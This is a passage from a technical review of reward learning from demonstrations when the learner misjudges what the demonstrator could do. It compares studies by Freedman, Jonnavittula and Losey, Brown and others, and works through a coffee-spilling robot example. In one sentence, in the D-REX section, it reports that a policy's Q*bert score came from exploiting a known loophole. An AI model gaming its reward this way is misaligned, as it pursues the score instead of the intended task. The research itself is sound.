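Now assume that the demonstrator would pick the same trajectory from either set, so ξ_X = ξ_Y. The second line then equals the first with its sign reversed. If each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order, an equally likely gain offsets every loss, and the expected regret is zero. Swapping the sets also reverses the sign of the entropy change, so its expected value is zero too.

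Such errors, which the paper calls "provably neutral", cancel only across a population in which overestimates and underestimates are mirror images. An individual error can still do harm, as the standard deviation of 0.49 in A1 and A2 shows, and a designer who always overestimates gets no benefit from somebody else's underestimate.

The experiment adds little independent support for the theorem. The published means, standard deviations and quartiles for A1 and A2 match to the last digit apart from their signs. Separate random samples would almost never match this closely, so the A2 cases are presumably the A1 cases with the sets exchanged. A3 offers a better test, because exchanging the sets in an A3 pair gives another A3 pair, so the theorem should hold within that class. The mean regret of −0.001 is consistent with this, but the positive median entropy change fits less well, since the distribution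 should be symmetric about zero. With 24 cases this may be chance, or the procedure may have drawn C_H and C_R in different ways.

### Would the demonstrator choose the same trajectory?

A demonstrator who always picks the best option meets the theorem's condition in all the A classes, because ξ* is in both sets. The condition fails in the B classes because the demonstrator can't show ξ* but would if they had the learner's set. The coffee user is an example, since anyone who wanted the cup upright and could keep it level would do so. Swapping the sets in a B pair also produces the case that Freedman and colleagues exclude, where the learner observes a trajectory outside its assumed choice set. The losses in B2 and B3 therefore have no matching gains in the experiment.

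A noisily rational demonstrator may pick different trajectories from the same set, so the condition fails for them as well. A weaker version of the theorem still holds. By Luce's axiom, among demonstrations that belong to both sets, a noisy demonstrator picks each with the same probability whichever set they choose from. If the researchers kept only those demonstrations and gave each pair of sets equal weight, regret would cancel even in the B classes.

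The coffee example shows that this offers little reassurance. Suppose a user wants the cup upright, with β = 5, and the robot can carry out any of the five trajectories. If the user can manage only the 75% and 100% spills but the learner assumes all five trajectories, expected regret is 0.78 of a cup. In the mirror case, the user can manage all five but the learner assumes only those two. Expected regret is then −0.78 among demonstrations that fit the learner's set, but a fully capable user who wants the cup upright produces one of these only 2.2% of the time. The gain is therefore rarely available to balance the loss, which is a risk with every demonstration from a limited user.

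### Noise that the demonstrator doesn't have

The simulated demonstrator never makes a mistake, but the learner treats every demonstration as a noisy choice. The experiment measures regret against the posterior computed with the true choice set, so even this baseline uses a wrong model, which makes negative regret harder to interpret. If the rest of the model were right, a learner with the true set would have the correct probabilities and would maximise expected reward under them. No learner with a wrong set could then do better from the same demonstration, averaged over rewards drawn from the prior. In this experiment, a wrong set may help by partly offsetting the false assumption of noise.

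The size of this effect depends on β, and the paper doesn't state which value the learner used. The learner's model was close to the demonstrator's actual behaviour if β was high, but if β was low, the learner underrated every demonstration, and the comparison between classes could look quite different with a matching demonstrator. Exact replication is impossible without this value, and the paper doesn't link to any code that might supply it.

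Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic, and planned to use more complex environments and choice sets based on real human biases. Nobody appears to have repeated the five-class comparison since. Later theoretical work on wrong models of the demonstrator, such as Skalse and Abate's, cites the paper but examines other errors. Freedman and colleagues' tentative advice to assume a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely, is therefore still based on these 24 cases per class.

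*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) returns to the peanuts problem in a setting where the choice set is known. It models people who compare two options at a time and may overlook what distinguishes them. The log odds of choosing one option equal the difference in reward times an attention multiplier, plus a default tendency, and the multiplier varies between comparisons. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, there are no default tendencies, and the multipliers are 0.1 for A against B, 0.5 for B against C and 0.05 for A against C. Most people choose the better option in every comparison. But a standard model that fits one score to each option, with equal numbers of each comparison, gives B about 0.13 and A only 0.07, because people notice B's advantage over C much more easily than A's advantage over B or C. Similarly, showing a shopper both packets of peanuts would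 correct the observer's choice set, but the shopper might still miss the difference between them by not reading the labels.

The most similar later test using demonstrations is by Jonnavittula and Losey, who simulated people with restricted vision, slow reactions or limited controls. In their experiments, a learner that overestimated what the demonstrator could do became overconfident, whereas A2 and B2 errors in the gridworlds tended to make the learner underconfident.

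## Whether to assume too few or too many trajectories

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner should err towards a large choice set, because a large set is less likely to omit the poor options that the demonstrator rejected. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one, because a learner that overrates a person's abilities will mistake their limits for preferences. Their findings also conflict. In Freedman and colleagues' gridworld experiments, learners with too small a set tended to be overconfident, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that such learners are too cautious.

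### Demonstrators who never make mistakes

The first three of Jonnavittula and Losey's four propositions assume that the demonstrator is perfectly rational (β → ∞), that C_R contains the demonstration, and that no two trajectories have the same reward. Under a candidate reward, the demonstration then has likelihood 1 if it is the best trajectory in C_R and 0 if it isn't, which eliminates that candidate.

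We can see how this works in the coffee example by adding a third candidate reward, "quarter-full", which is highest when exactly a quarter of the coffee stays in the cup. Each candidate has a prior probability of one third, and the user, who wants the cup upright, shows the 75% spill.

| Assumed choice set | "Upright" | "Spill" | "Quarter-full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
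| 75% and 100% (the true set) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| All five trajectories | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% and 75% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

According to Proposition 1, overestimating the choice set makes the learner overconfident and underestimating it makes the learner too cautious, compared with a learner that knows the true set. Adding trajectories to C_R increases Z, so the likelihood can only fall or stay the same. Since the likelihood is always 0 or 1, a larger set eliminates at least as many candidates as a smaller one. In the first three rows, the entropy of the posterior falls from 1.10 to 0.69 to 0. Inferring lower entropy from fewer candidates requires a uniform prior, but the proposition omits this condition. If the prior were 0.9 for one candidate and 0.05 for each of the other two, eliminating the most probable candidate would raise the entropy from 0.39 to 0.69.

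According to Proposition 2, a learner that overestimates can end up certain of the wrong reward. The demonstrator picks the best trajectory in C_H, but if C_R contains a better one under the true reward, the learner rules out the true reward. With all five trajectories, the learner is certain of "quarter-full". Further demonstrations can't correct the mistake, because a candidate with probability zero stays at zero.

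Proposition 3 covers the worst case of underestimating, in which C_R contains only the demonstration, so the learner can't eliminate any candidate reward and learns nothing. The proof's assumptions also imply that underestimating never eliminates the true reward or lowers its probability below the prior, because the best trajectory in C_H is still the best in any subset of C_H that includes it.

This guarantee comes from leaving out impossible trajectories and has little to do with the set's size. The set in the last row is as small as the true one, but it includes a 50% spill that the user can't achieve, and "upright" is eliminated. None of the propositions covers a set like this, which omits some of the user's options and adds impossible ones.

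The guarantee also fails if the demonstrator makes mistakes. Suppose an expert can produce all five trajectories and wants the cup upright but accidentally spills 25%, which happens about 20% of the time at β = 5. If "upright" and "spill" are the only candidate rewards, a learner using the true choice set gives "upright" a probability of 0.92, while one that assumes the expert could only have spilled 0% or 25% gives it 0.22. The smaller set omits the three worse trajectories that the expert avoided and keeps the better one, so underestimating misleads the learner rather than just leaving it uncertain.

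### Waiting for the demonstrator to reveal the set

A learner could avoid guessing by waiting until the demonstrator has shown everything they can do, and using the demonstrations themselves as C_R. Proposition 4 shows why this may take too long. If the rewards in C_H are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability that a particular worst trajectory appears at least once in N demonstrations is at most

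1 − [(|C_H| − 2 + exp β) / (|C_H| − 1 + exp β)]^N

where |C_H| is the number of trajectories in the set. The worst trajectory is most likely to appear when one trajectory has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. Z is then exp β + |C_H| − 1, and the worst trajectory contributes 1 to it. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who can either tilt the mug or flip it over. At β = 5, the user flips it with a probability of at most 1 in 149 each time, so the chance of seeing this in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. In five demonstrations it is about 3%.

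This result depends on the scale of the rewards, though it doesn't assume perfect rationality. Rescaling puts the two options one unit apart, whereas the 75% and 100% spills in the coffee example differ by only 0.25. At β = 5, that user would spill everything 22% of the time, and three demonstrations would have a 53% chance of including a complete spill. Waiting therefore works for alternatives that are almost as good as the best one, but not for much worse ones, which are often the most informative because a wrong reward may rate them highly.

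Even varied demonstrations may reveal little about the reward. Suppose a user shows several different trajectories once each, and the learner takes exactly those as the choice set. A reward with zero weights then predicts their average features, so the best-fitting reward values all the trajectories equally. With this choice set, the learner can only get information from how often the user repeats each trajectory.

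### Why the findings on confidence conflict

Proposition 1 doesn't apply to the gridworlds of Freedman and colleagues, because their learner treats the demonstrator as noisy. With a finite β, a larger choice set still lowers the likelihood of the demonstration under every reward, but the posterior depends on how much that likelihood falls under one reward compared with another.

A small calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows how a larger set can make the learner less confident. Let β = 1, and suppose two rewards, θ₁ and θ₂, are equally probable at the start. The demonstrator shows trajectory c. The only alternative is a, which is worse than c by 1 under θ₁ and better by 1 under θ₂. Then

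P(c | θ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73

P(c | θ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27

and the posterior for θ₁ is 0.73. Now add a trajectory b, which is worse than c by only 0.1 under θ₁ but by 3 under θ₂:

P(c | θ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1) + exp(−0.1)) = 0.44

P(c | θ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(1) + exp(−3)) = 0.27

The posterior for θ₁ falls to 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.27) = 0.62, and the entropy rises from 0.58 to 0.66. Under θ₁, b is nearly tied with c and takes almost as much probability. Under θ₂, the demonstrator would rarely choose b, so adding it barely changes the other choice probabilities. The effect disappears when the demonstrator is perfectly rational, because c is then the best option under θ₁ and not under θ₂, with or without b, and the learner is certain of θ₁. At β = 10 the posterior for θ₁ already exceeds 0.999 with both choice sets.

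Near-ties were probably common in the gridworlds. Every trajectory in those choice sets was optimal under some candidate reward, and a trajectory that is optimal for one set of weights is usually close to optimal for slightly different weights. Jonnavittula and Losey instead simulated people with limited abilities, so overestimating the choice set added trajectories much better than anything the person could do. Those extra trajectories make a learner confident in the wrong reward, as in the coffee example. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it, and the value of β in the gridworlds is unknown.

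### Which advice suits which demonstrator

The disagreement over what to assume is narrower than it looks. For a demonstrator with limited abilities, Freedman and colleagues report results that favour the small set, with lower mean regret when the assumed set only left trajectories out (class A1) than when it only added trajectories and one of the added trajectories was the best (B2). With so few cases, though, the difference could easily be chance. Their case for a large set rests mainly on B3, where the assumed set both adds and omits trajectories, a kind of error that Jonnavittula and Losey don't analyse.

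Assuming a larger set makes a learner less likely to omit options that the demonstrator rejected, but more likely to include options they never had. The table shows both drawbacks in the coffee example by comparing a learner that assumes all five trajectories with one that assumes only the demonstrated spill and the next larger spill, if any. β is 5, and the candidates are again "upright" and "spill".

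| Demonstrator | Spill shown | Posterior for "upright", all five | Posterior for "upright", small set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who wants the cup upright | 0% | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Limited user who wants the cup upright | 75% | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Expert who wants to spill | 75% | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Expert who wants to spill | 100% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The large set gives the right answer every time with an expert, where the small one is either less certain or wrong, but only the small set gives the right answer with the limited user. The two people who spill 75% want opposite things but give the learner identical evidence, so no rule about set size can be right for both. The learner needs information about what the person can do to choose between the sets.

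A designer who knows that users are skilled and attentive has good reason to follow Freedman and colleagues. For an assistive arm with an awkward joystick, a small set of trajectories is the better default, provided users could have produced all of them.

### Building alternatives from the demonstration

Jonnavittula and Losey try to meet this condition by assuming that people can do things similar to or simpler than what they have done. Their algorithm starts with the demonstrations as C_R, adds altered versions of each one, and applies the usual Bayesian update.

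Noisy variants represent small slips, such as pushing the joystick up instead of right. The algorithm draws a random disturbance σ and bends the trajectory:

ξ′ = ξ + Aσ

The matrix A determines the shape of the bend.

Sparser variants represent a user who gives fewer commands. Let U = (u¹, u², …) be a sequence of joystick inputs and g(U) the trajectory they produce. The algorithm looks for the inputs

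U* = argmin ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

and adds g(U*) to the set. The first term keeps the new trajectory close to the demonstration. In the second, ‖U‖₁ is the total size of all the inputs, so a larger λ favours doing less.

Steadier variants represent a user who changes the input less from one moment to the next:

U* = argmin ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ Σ ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖²

Suppose a pass consists of two inputs, 1 and 0.2, and the trajectory is those two numbers. With λ = 0.25, the sparser variant has inputs of 0.8 and 0, so the small adjustment disappears. The steadier variant has inputs of about 0.87 and 0.33, which are closer together than the originals.

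For the coffee task, the simpler variants are the important ones. If moving the arm sideways tips the cup, the user has to keep adding small rotations to compensate. A variant without those rotations tips the cup further. If that variant spills all the coffee, C_R becomes the true set, and the learner favours "upright".

### Four simulations and a user study

Jonnavittula and Losey compared their algorithm with a learner that knew the true choice set, a Bayesian learner that assumed the person could give any demonstration, and a learner that used only noisy variants. They simulated people with different values of β in four environments, each with a short list of possible rewards that the researchers had written by hand:

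| Environment | Task | Simulated limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld | Steer a point to a goal while avoiding lava | Sees only a small area around the point |
| Cartpole | Keep a pole balanced on a moving cart | Can't change the input quickly |
| Lander | Land a spacecraft on the moon | Can't change the input quickly |
| Swarm | Drive three cars through an obstacle course | Controls one car at a time |

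Their algorithm recovered what the simulated people wanted from these poor demonstrations. The learner that assumed every demonstration was possible had lower entropy than the learner with the true set, and both methods based on generated variants had higher entropy. The simulated people were noisy, so this supports the pattern in Proposition 1 beyond perfect rationality, at least for people with similar limitations.

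The researchers then asked ten students to teach a seven-jointed robot arm, using a joystick with only two directions of control. In one task, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to drop rubbish in a bin, but users could control only the position of its hand. In another, they had to stack a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's movements. The third was the coffee task, with controls that also tilted the cup when users moved it across the table.

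Each participant gave three to five demonstrations per task. The learner had to infer continuous reward weights, so it sampled from the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings method, a random search that visits more probable weights more often. Jonnavittula and Losey measured the distance between the true and inferred weights, as well as regret relative to the best trajectory under the true reward.

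The learner that assumed any demonstration was possible reproduced the participants' flawed behaviour. Noisy variants alone weren't enough to reveal what people wanted, but adding sparser and steadier variants led to low error and nearly optimal trajectories. In a survey, participants rated the full method higher than both alternatives for how well it learned, how intuitive its behaviour was, how far it extrapolated from their demonstrations, and whether they would trust it or use it again (p < 0.01).

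This is good evidence that simpler variants help when the controls prevent people from showing what they want. But all three tasks were designed to create that situation, so the study can't measure how much the method loses with a capable demonstrator. The participants were students with an average age of 22 whose difficulties came from the experimental setup, and a person with a motor impairment may find different things easy.

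### What the variants take for granted

The difference between the demonstration and its variants determines which way the learner adjusts each weight. Fitting moves the model's average features towards the demonstration's, so if all the weights start at zero, each one initially increases if the demonstration has more of that feature than the average trajectory in C_R, and decreases if it has less. If the variants spill more than the demonstration, the learner infers that the user dislikes spilling. But a variant that spills only 50% would cancel the evidence from one that spills everything.

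The algorithm doesn't guarantee that the variants will be worse. If a user's hand shakes, the steadier version of their input might spill only 50%. The learner would then treat this smoother trajectory as an option the user rejected, and the posterior for "upright" would fall to 0.22. Constant inputs are harder than changing ones for this user, contrary to what Jonnavittula and Losey assume.

Small random deformations have a similar problem. If a slight change could still improve a trajectory, a small random deformation is about as likely to improve it as to make it worse. Random deformations reliably make a trajectory worse only if it is already near a local peak of the reward. Levine and Koltun assume that skilled drivers' trajectories are near such a peak, but those of an inexperienced user of a robot arm are less likely to be.

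In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) explicitly assume that a person's demonstration is better than noisy deformations of it. They train a neural network to give the demonstration a higher reward than the deformations, and they treat a person's push to correct the arm's path the same way. A designer doesn't have to supply features. But because the network is trained to score the demonstration above every generated alternative, it will learn the wrong ranking when an alternative is in fact better.

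The variants don't meet McFadden's condition for treating them as a sample from a larger choice set, because the learner builds them around the trajectory that the person chose. If ξ′ is the sparser version of ξ, the sparser version of ξ′ will usually be a third trajectory, so the procedure would never have produced the same set if the person had shown ξ′. McFadden's correction would then remove ξ′ and leave the demonstration with a probability of 1 under every reward, so the sample would contain no information about the reward. The variants are informative only if the person could have produced them and considered doing so.

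The designer's settings also affect the learner's confidence. In the coffee example at β = 5, the posterior for "upright" is 0.56 if the only variant spills 5 percentage points more than the demonstration, and 0.78 if it spills 25 points more. The person has done the same thing in both cases, and only λ or the amount of noise differs. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that these settings need tuning and that the right values may depend on the environment. Tuning is difficult without knowing the true reward, which the learner is trying to find. A set made entirely of worse variants also puts the demonstration at its edge, so the data alone don't limit the size of the weights.

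### Ranking trajectories by their noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) makes a weaker assumption. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first train a cloned policy on the demonstrations. They then generate trajectories from it at several noise levels, where the noise level is the fraction of the time the policy acts at random. The method assumes that the original behaviour is better than random and that more noise makes it worse on average, so a single noisy trajectory may still be better than the demonstration.

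The learner treats each pair of trajectories from different noise levels as a choice in which someone preferred the less noisy one:

P(ξᵢ preferred to ξⱼ) = exp(r(ξᵢ)) / (exp(r(ξᵢ)) + exp(r(ξⱼ)))

This is the exponential rule with β = 1 and a choice set of two. Nobody made these choices, so the preferences come entirely from the assumption about noise. Features that become more common as the noise increases get a lower reward, and features that are equally common at every level have little effect. Brown and colleagues regard the relative entropy method of Boularias and colleagues as a special case with a single noise level. The noise-only learner in Jonnavittula and Losey's experiments was a modified D-REX without the ranking, so their results don't show how the full method would have performed.

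Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, with partly trained programs as demonstrators. A new policy trained on the inferred reward beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the policy scored 973 and the best demonstration scored 188. The exception was Pong, where the policy scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. These figures are the best of three training runs, and the Q*bert score came from exploiting a known loophole. The results show that a learner can do better than its demonstrator without being told how good the demonstrations are, but not whether the approach works with human demonstrators, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a partly trained program.

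Ranking also discards information about how much worse one trajectory is than another. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) proves that with three noise levels, D-REX places the middle trajectory's reward exactly halfway between the other two, whether the levels are 0%, 1% and 100% or 0%, 50% and 100%. In ten simulated tasks, performance instead followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased. Such a curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under the D-REX assumption.

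Chen and colleagues therefore use a rough initial reward to estimate the curve for each task, then fit the final reward to that curve. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.62 for D-REX. The method still assumes that noise makes behaviour worse, but it estimates by how much.

Noise may also fail to produce the most informative bad behaviour. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay point out in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) that a robot cheetah acting at random will roughly stay where it is, whereas running backwards would be much worse. Adding noise while a robot is idle also does little harm. They tried three other ways to generate worse behaviour: training the imitating program on fewer demonstrations, making its network smaller, and forcing more of the network's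 connections towards zero.

The last method worked best for HalfCheetah, with a correlation of 0.996 between the inferred and true rewards, compared with 0.941 for noise. For Ant it was the worst of the three new methods, at 0.741, while noise reached 0.970. All three also produced policies for Ant that performed worse than the average demonstration. The researchers conclude that probably no single way of generating bad behaviour suits every task. The same is likely true of the variants for a robot arm, where the most useful kind depends on how the person's controls go wrong.

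Using several demonstrators can reduce the need for artificial alternatives, but doesn't remove it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everyone's behaviour mixes the same good and bad components in different proportions. The method learns to separate the two components by predicting which demonstrator produced each action. It still needs at least one expert judgement to determine which component is good. If no demonstrator ever holds the cup level, that behaviour won't appear in either component.

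### Nearby actions as possible intentions

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, treat nearby alternatives as movements the person may have meant to make, whereas the earlier reward-learning method that Losey developed with Jonnavittula treats them as movements the person could have made but chose not to. If a user tilts the cup slightly and could have held it a little straighter, the earlier method would count the straighter movement as evidence that the user didn't mind the tilt. The newer method, Counter-BC, would allow for the possibility that the user was trying to make the straighter movement.

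Counter-BC learns a policy directly, without inferring a reward. For each demonstrated action a in state s, it considers all actions within a distance Δ:

C(s, a) = {a′ : ‖a − a′‖ ≤ Δ}

Despite the notation, this is a set of possible intentions and not a choice set. If π(a′ | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a′, the method minimises

−Σ π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s), summed over the demonstrated states and the actions in C(s, a)

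where π̂ is the same policy with its probabilities rescaled to sum to one within C(s, a). The loss is small when the policy confidently picks any action inside the circle. Since neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar states, the policy settles on actions that vary smoothly from one state to the next, and small inconsistencies in the demonstrations disappear. With Δ = 0 the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

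Sagheb and Losey asked 20 people to teach a robot arm to play air hockey with a joystick. Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often, and needed less time per hit, than robots trained with ordinary cloning or with two other methods for imperfect demonstrations. In simulations with human demonstrators, performance improved as Δ increased from zero and then declined. If Δ is much larger than the errors in the demonstrations, the method can do worse than ordinary cloning. So this method also needs tuning, and Sagheb and Losey recommend a Δ between 0.2 and 0.5 after scaling the actions to a standard range.

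The comparison measures how well robots imitate, so it doesn't show which interpretation is better for inferring a reward. Counter-BC works best when people make inconsistent mistakes around a shared intention. It has trouble when a task can be done well in several ways, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, because it tends to settle on one of them. It also can't correct for a limitation that affects every demonstration in the same way. If the coffee user always tilts the cup in the same way, a policy that copies the tilt already has the lowest possible loss, and nothing in the method favours holding the cup straighter.

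## Learning what the demonstrator could do together with what they wanted

Methods that generate variants of a demonstration still settle the choice set before they infer the reward. A learner can instead treat the choice set as a second unknown:

P(θ, C | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ, C) · P(θ, C)

P(θ, C) is a joint prior over pairs of a reward θ and a choice set C. Many such pairs can explain the same demonstration, so most methods fix or heavily restrict one element to learn the other.

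### Inferring limits when the reward is known

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the reward and has to find the constraints, meaning the states, actions or features that the demonstrator must avoid. For N demonstrations, the log-likelihood is

β Σ r(ξᵢ) − N log Z(C)

The first term is fixed because the reward and the demonstrations are. The learner can therefore raise the likelihood only by shrinking Z(C), and it cannot rule out anything the person did. The best constraint removes the most probable trajectories among those the person never demonstrated.

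Suppose the learner knows that the coffee user wants the cup upright, and sees three demonstrations of the 75% spill. It starts with all five trajectories and rules them out one at a time (β = 5):

| Trajectory ruled out | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0% spilled | 3.76 |
| 25% spilled | 3.80 |
| 50% spilled | 3.94 |
| 100% spilled | 0.76 |

The first three steps raise the log-likelihood by 11.5 and leave the learner with the true choice set. The fourth step raises it further by ruling out spilling everything, which the user can easily do but hasn't yet done. Without some constraint, the learner will always rule out every option it hasn't seen the user choose.

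One way to limit the number of constraints is to penalize each one, as in the likelihood that *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives for this approach. In the coffee example, any penalty between about 0.8 and 3.8 per trajectory produces the true set. Scobee and Sastry instead add constraints greedily and stop when the next one would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed distributions of trajectories by less than a threshold. They prove that the constraints found this way cover at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would cover.

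The threshold is harder to justify. Scobee and Sastry use 0.1 in their experiments, but the fourth step in the table improves the fit by 0.25 per demonstration, so the learner would wrongly rule out the complete spill. The rule also ignores the number of demonstrations by design, so it would treat three identical spills the same as three hundred, although only the three hundred would be good evidence that the user can't spill everything.

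Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 demonstrations. It recovered constraints of all three types but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the demonstrator would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed, and demonstrations can reveal only constraints that affect the demonstrator's behavior. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had already estimated a reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method found the obstacle but missed some of the squares it covered and wrongly marked three others.

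With this approach, the learner can infer a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If a helper once steadied the coffee user's hand and the cup lost only 25% of its contents, the learner could no longer rule out that trajectory, even after a hundred ordinary demonstrations.

Later work on inverse constrained reinforcement learning mostly changes how the learner represents and searches for constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that alternate between fitting a feasibility function by gradient steps and searching for the best policy under the current constraints. According to that paper, these algorithms generally assume a known reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

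Knowing the reward isn't enough to tell whether a constraint is a physical limit or a rule. Scobee and Sastry use the word for anything "infeasible or prohibited", and their example of a car includes both a speed limit and an engine too weak to accelerate faster. The difference is irrelevant for predicting this driver on this road, but it matters for a robot that will act on the driver's behalf, since a stronger engine would let the car accelerate faster without changing the speed limit.

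### Inferring how the person thinks the arm works

A person may also demonstrate badly because they misunderstand the controls. Suppose the coffee user pushes the joystick sideways, expecting the cup to stay level, but the arm tips it and spills 75% of the coffee. The user meant to choose the level cup. If they also believed all five trajectories were available, a learner that accounts for these beliefs would give "upright" a probability of 0.99. A learner that assumes they expected the spill gives it 0.08.

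Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use a person's behaviour to infer what they believe their actions will do. They use the maximum-causal-entropy recursion but replace the real transition probabilities with the ones the person believes in. The learner first watches the person perform tasks with known rewards and adjusts the believed transitions until the person's actions look nearly optimal. It then keeps those beliefs fixed and infers the reward on a new task.

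One known task is too few to identify the user's beliefs. If the learner has only seen the user try to keep the cup level, it can explain any movement by supposing the user expected it to level the cup. A second task, such as pouring the coffee into a sink, rules out many of these explanations because the same beliefs must explain the user's movements in both tasks. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that every outcome the user expects is one that some real action would produce. The learner then only has to work out which action the user thinks they are taking.

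In a simulated grid, the standard method failed to learn the reward from people with false beliefs, while the two-step method learned it accurately. Reddy and colleagues also tried estimating the reward and the beliefs simultaneously, which did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. They add that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

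They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, with nine landing sites as the known tasks. The model that best explained the players' actions ran slower than the real game, as though the players underestimated how quickly the craft would fall. The researchers used this model to translate each player's input into the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players then landed successfully more often and crashed less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

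This is fairly good evidence that the model captured something about the players, but it doesn't test reward inference, which the researchers tried only with simulated people. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could have made landing easier even if the model of the players' beliefs was wrong. The method assumes that beliefs stay the same, so it suits someone who still finds the arm confusing after practice better than someone who is learning with every pass.

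### Averaging over possible choice sets

If no task with a known reward is available, the learner can list several possible choice sets and average over them. In the two-stage model that the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1977, a person first draws a choice set from some distribution and then chooses from it:

P(ξ | θ) = Σ P(C) · P(ξ | θ, C), summed over the possible choice sets C

Suppose the learner thinks the coffee user is equally likely to have the limited set {75%, 100%} or all five trajectories. The 75% spill then has a probability of 0.40 under "upright" (the average of 0.78 and 0.017) and 0.21 under "spill" (the average of 0.22 and 0.20), so the posterior for "upright" is 0.65. The learner favours "upright" as long as it gives the limited set a probability of at least 25%, so a designer doesn't need to be sure that the user has a disability.

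With several demonstrations, the learner has to multiply their likelihoods within each choice set before averaging over choice sets, because the user's abilities don't change between demonstrations. Three demonstrations of the 75% spill raise the posterior for "upright" to 0.96. If the learner averaged separately for each demonstration, as though the user drew new abilities every time, the posterior would reach only 0.87.

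P(C) is difficult to determine. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of methods for cases where data can only narrow down an answer, calls learning preferences from unobserved choice sets "a formidable task". It concludes that researchers need either restrictions on how choice sets form or richer data about them.

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, show how much can still be learned about preferences with almost no restrictions on choice sets. They assume only that everyone has at least some minimum number of options, and let choice sets depend on preferences in any way. A person who has at least m of the n possible options and always picks the best one available must pick one of the n − m + 1 best options overall. They keep every distribution of preferences that could produce the observed choices under this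 rule, so their estimate is a range.

They applied this to households choosing the deductible on their car insurance, the amount a household pays itself before the insurer covers the rest. The choices were consistent with low average risk aversion, but explaining the choices of more than three in four households required a restricted choice set. Other researchers had reported risk aversion that seemed implausibly high, which had encouraged new theories of how people evaluate risks. Barseghyan and colleagues' results suggest that economists should also ask which deductibles people evaluated.

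Even the weak assumption that the user has some minimum number of options can mislead the learner. If the learner assumes that the coffee user has at least two of the five trajectories, a perfect chooser must pick one of the best four. The 75% spill is among the best four under both "upright" and "spill", so the learner rules out neither. If it assumes at least three, the choice must be one of the best three. The 75% spill is only fourth best under "upright", so the learner would rule out "upright", which is the true preference. The error arises because this user has only two options.

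### When the choice set depends on the reward

The average above used the same P(C) for both rewards, but people often acquire abilities because they want to use them. Suppose 30% of users are limited to the 75% and 100% spills. If this share is the same whatever they want, one 75% spill gives "upright" a posterior of 0.54. Now suppose most people who want the cup upright have practised, so only 10% of them are limited, compared with 50% of those who want to spill. If the two groups are equally large, 30% of users are still limited overall, but the posterior for "upright" falls to 0.30.

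Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, study this kind of dependence. In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose one 75% of the time. Adding a fish to the options changes neither figure. But cat people usually see only a cat and a dog, while dog people usually see all three animals. An observer who can't tell the two groups apart will see people choose the dog 50% of the time without a fish on offer and 70% of the time with one. The fish seems to make dogs more attractive, but the rate is higher only because people who are offered a fish are more likely to be dog people.

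They prove that a population of people who all follow the exponential rule can produce any pattern of choice probabilities if choice sets can vary in any way with the chooser. Without restrictions on choice sets, no pattern of choices could count against the rule.

Two well-known surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops show how this can happen. Researchers had assumed the choice sets in these data, including walking only for people less than four miles from their destination and driving only for people with a licence and a car. Other studies had used the data as evidence that the set of available options changes people's preferences. Tomlinson and colleagues found that this effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for differences between the travellers (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping).

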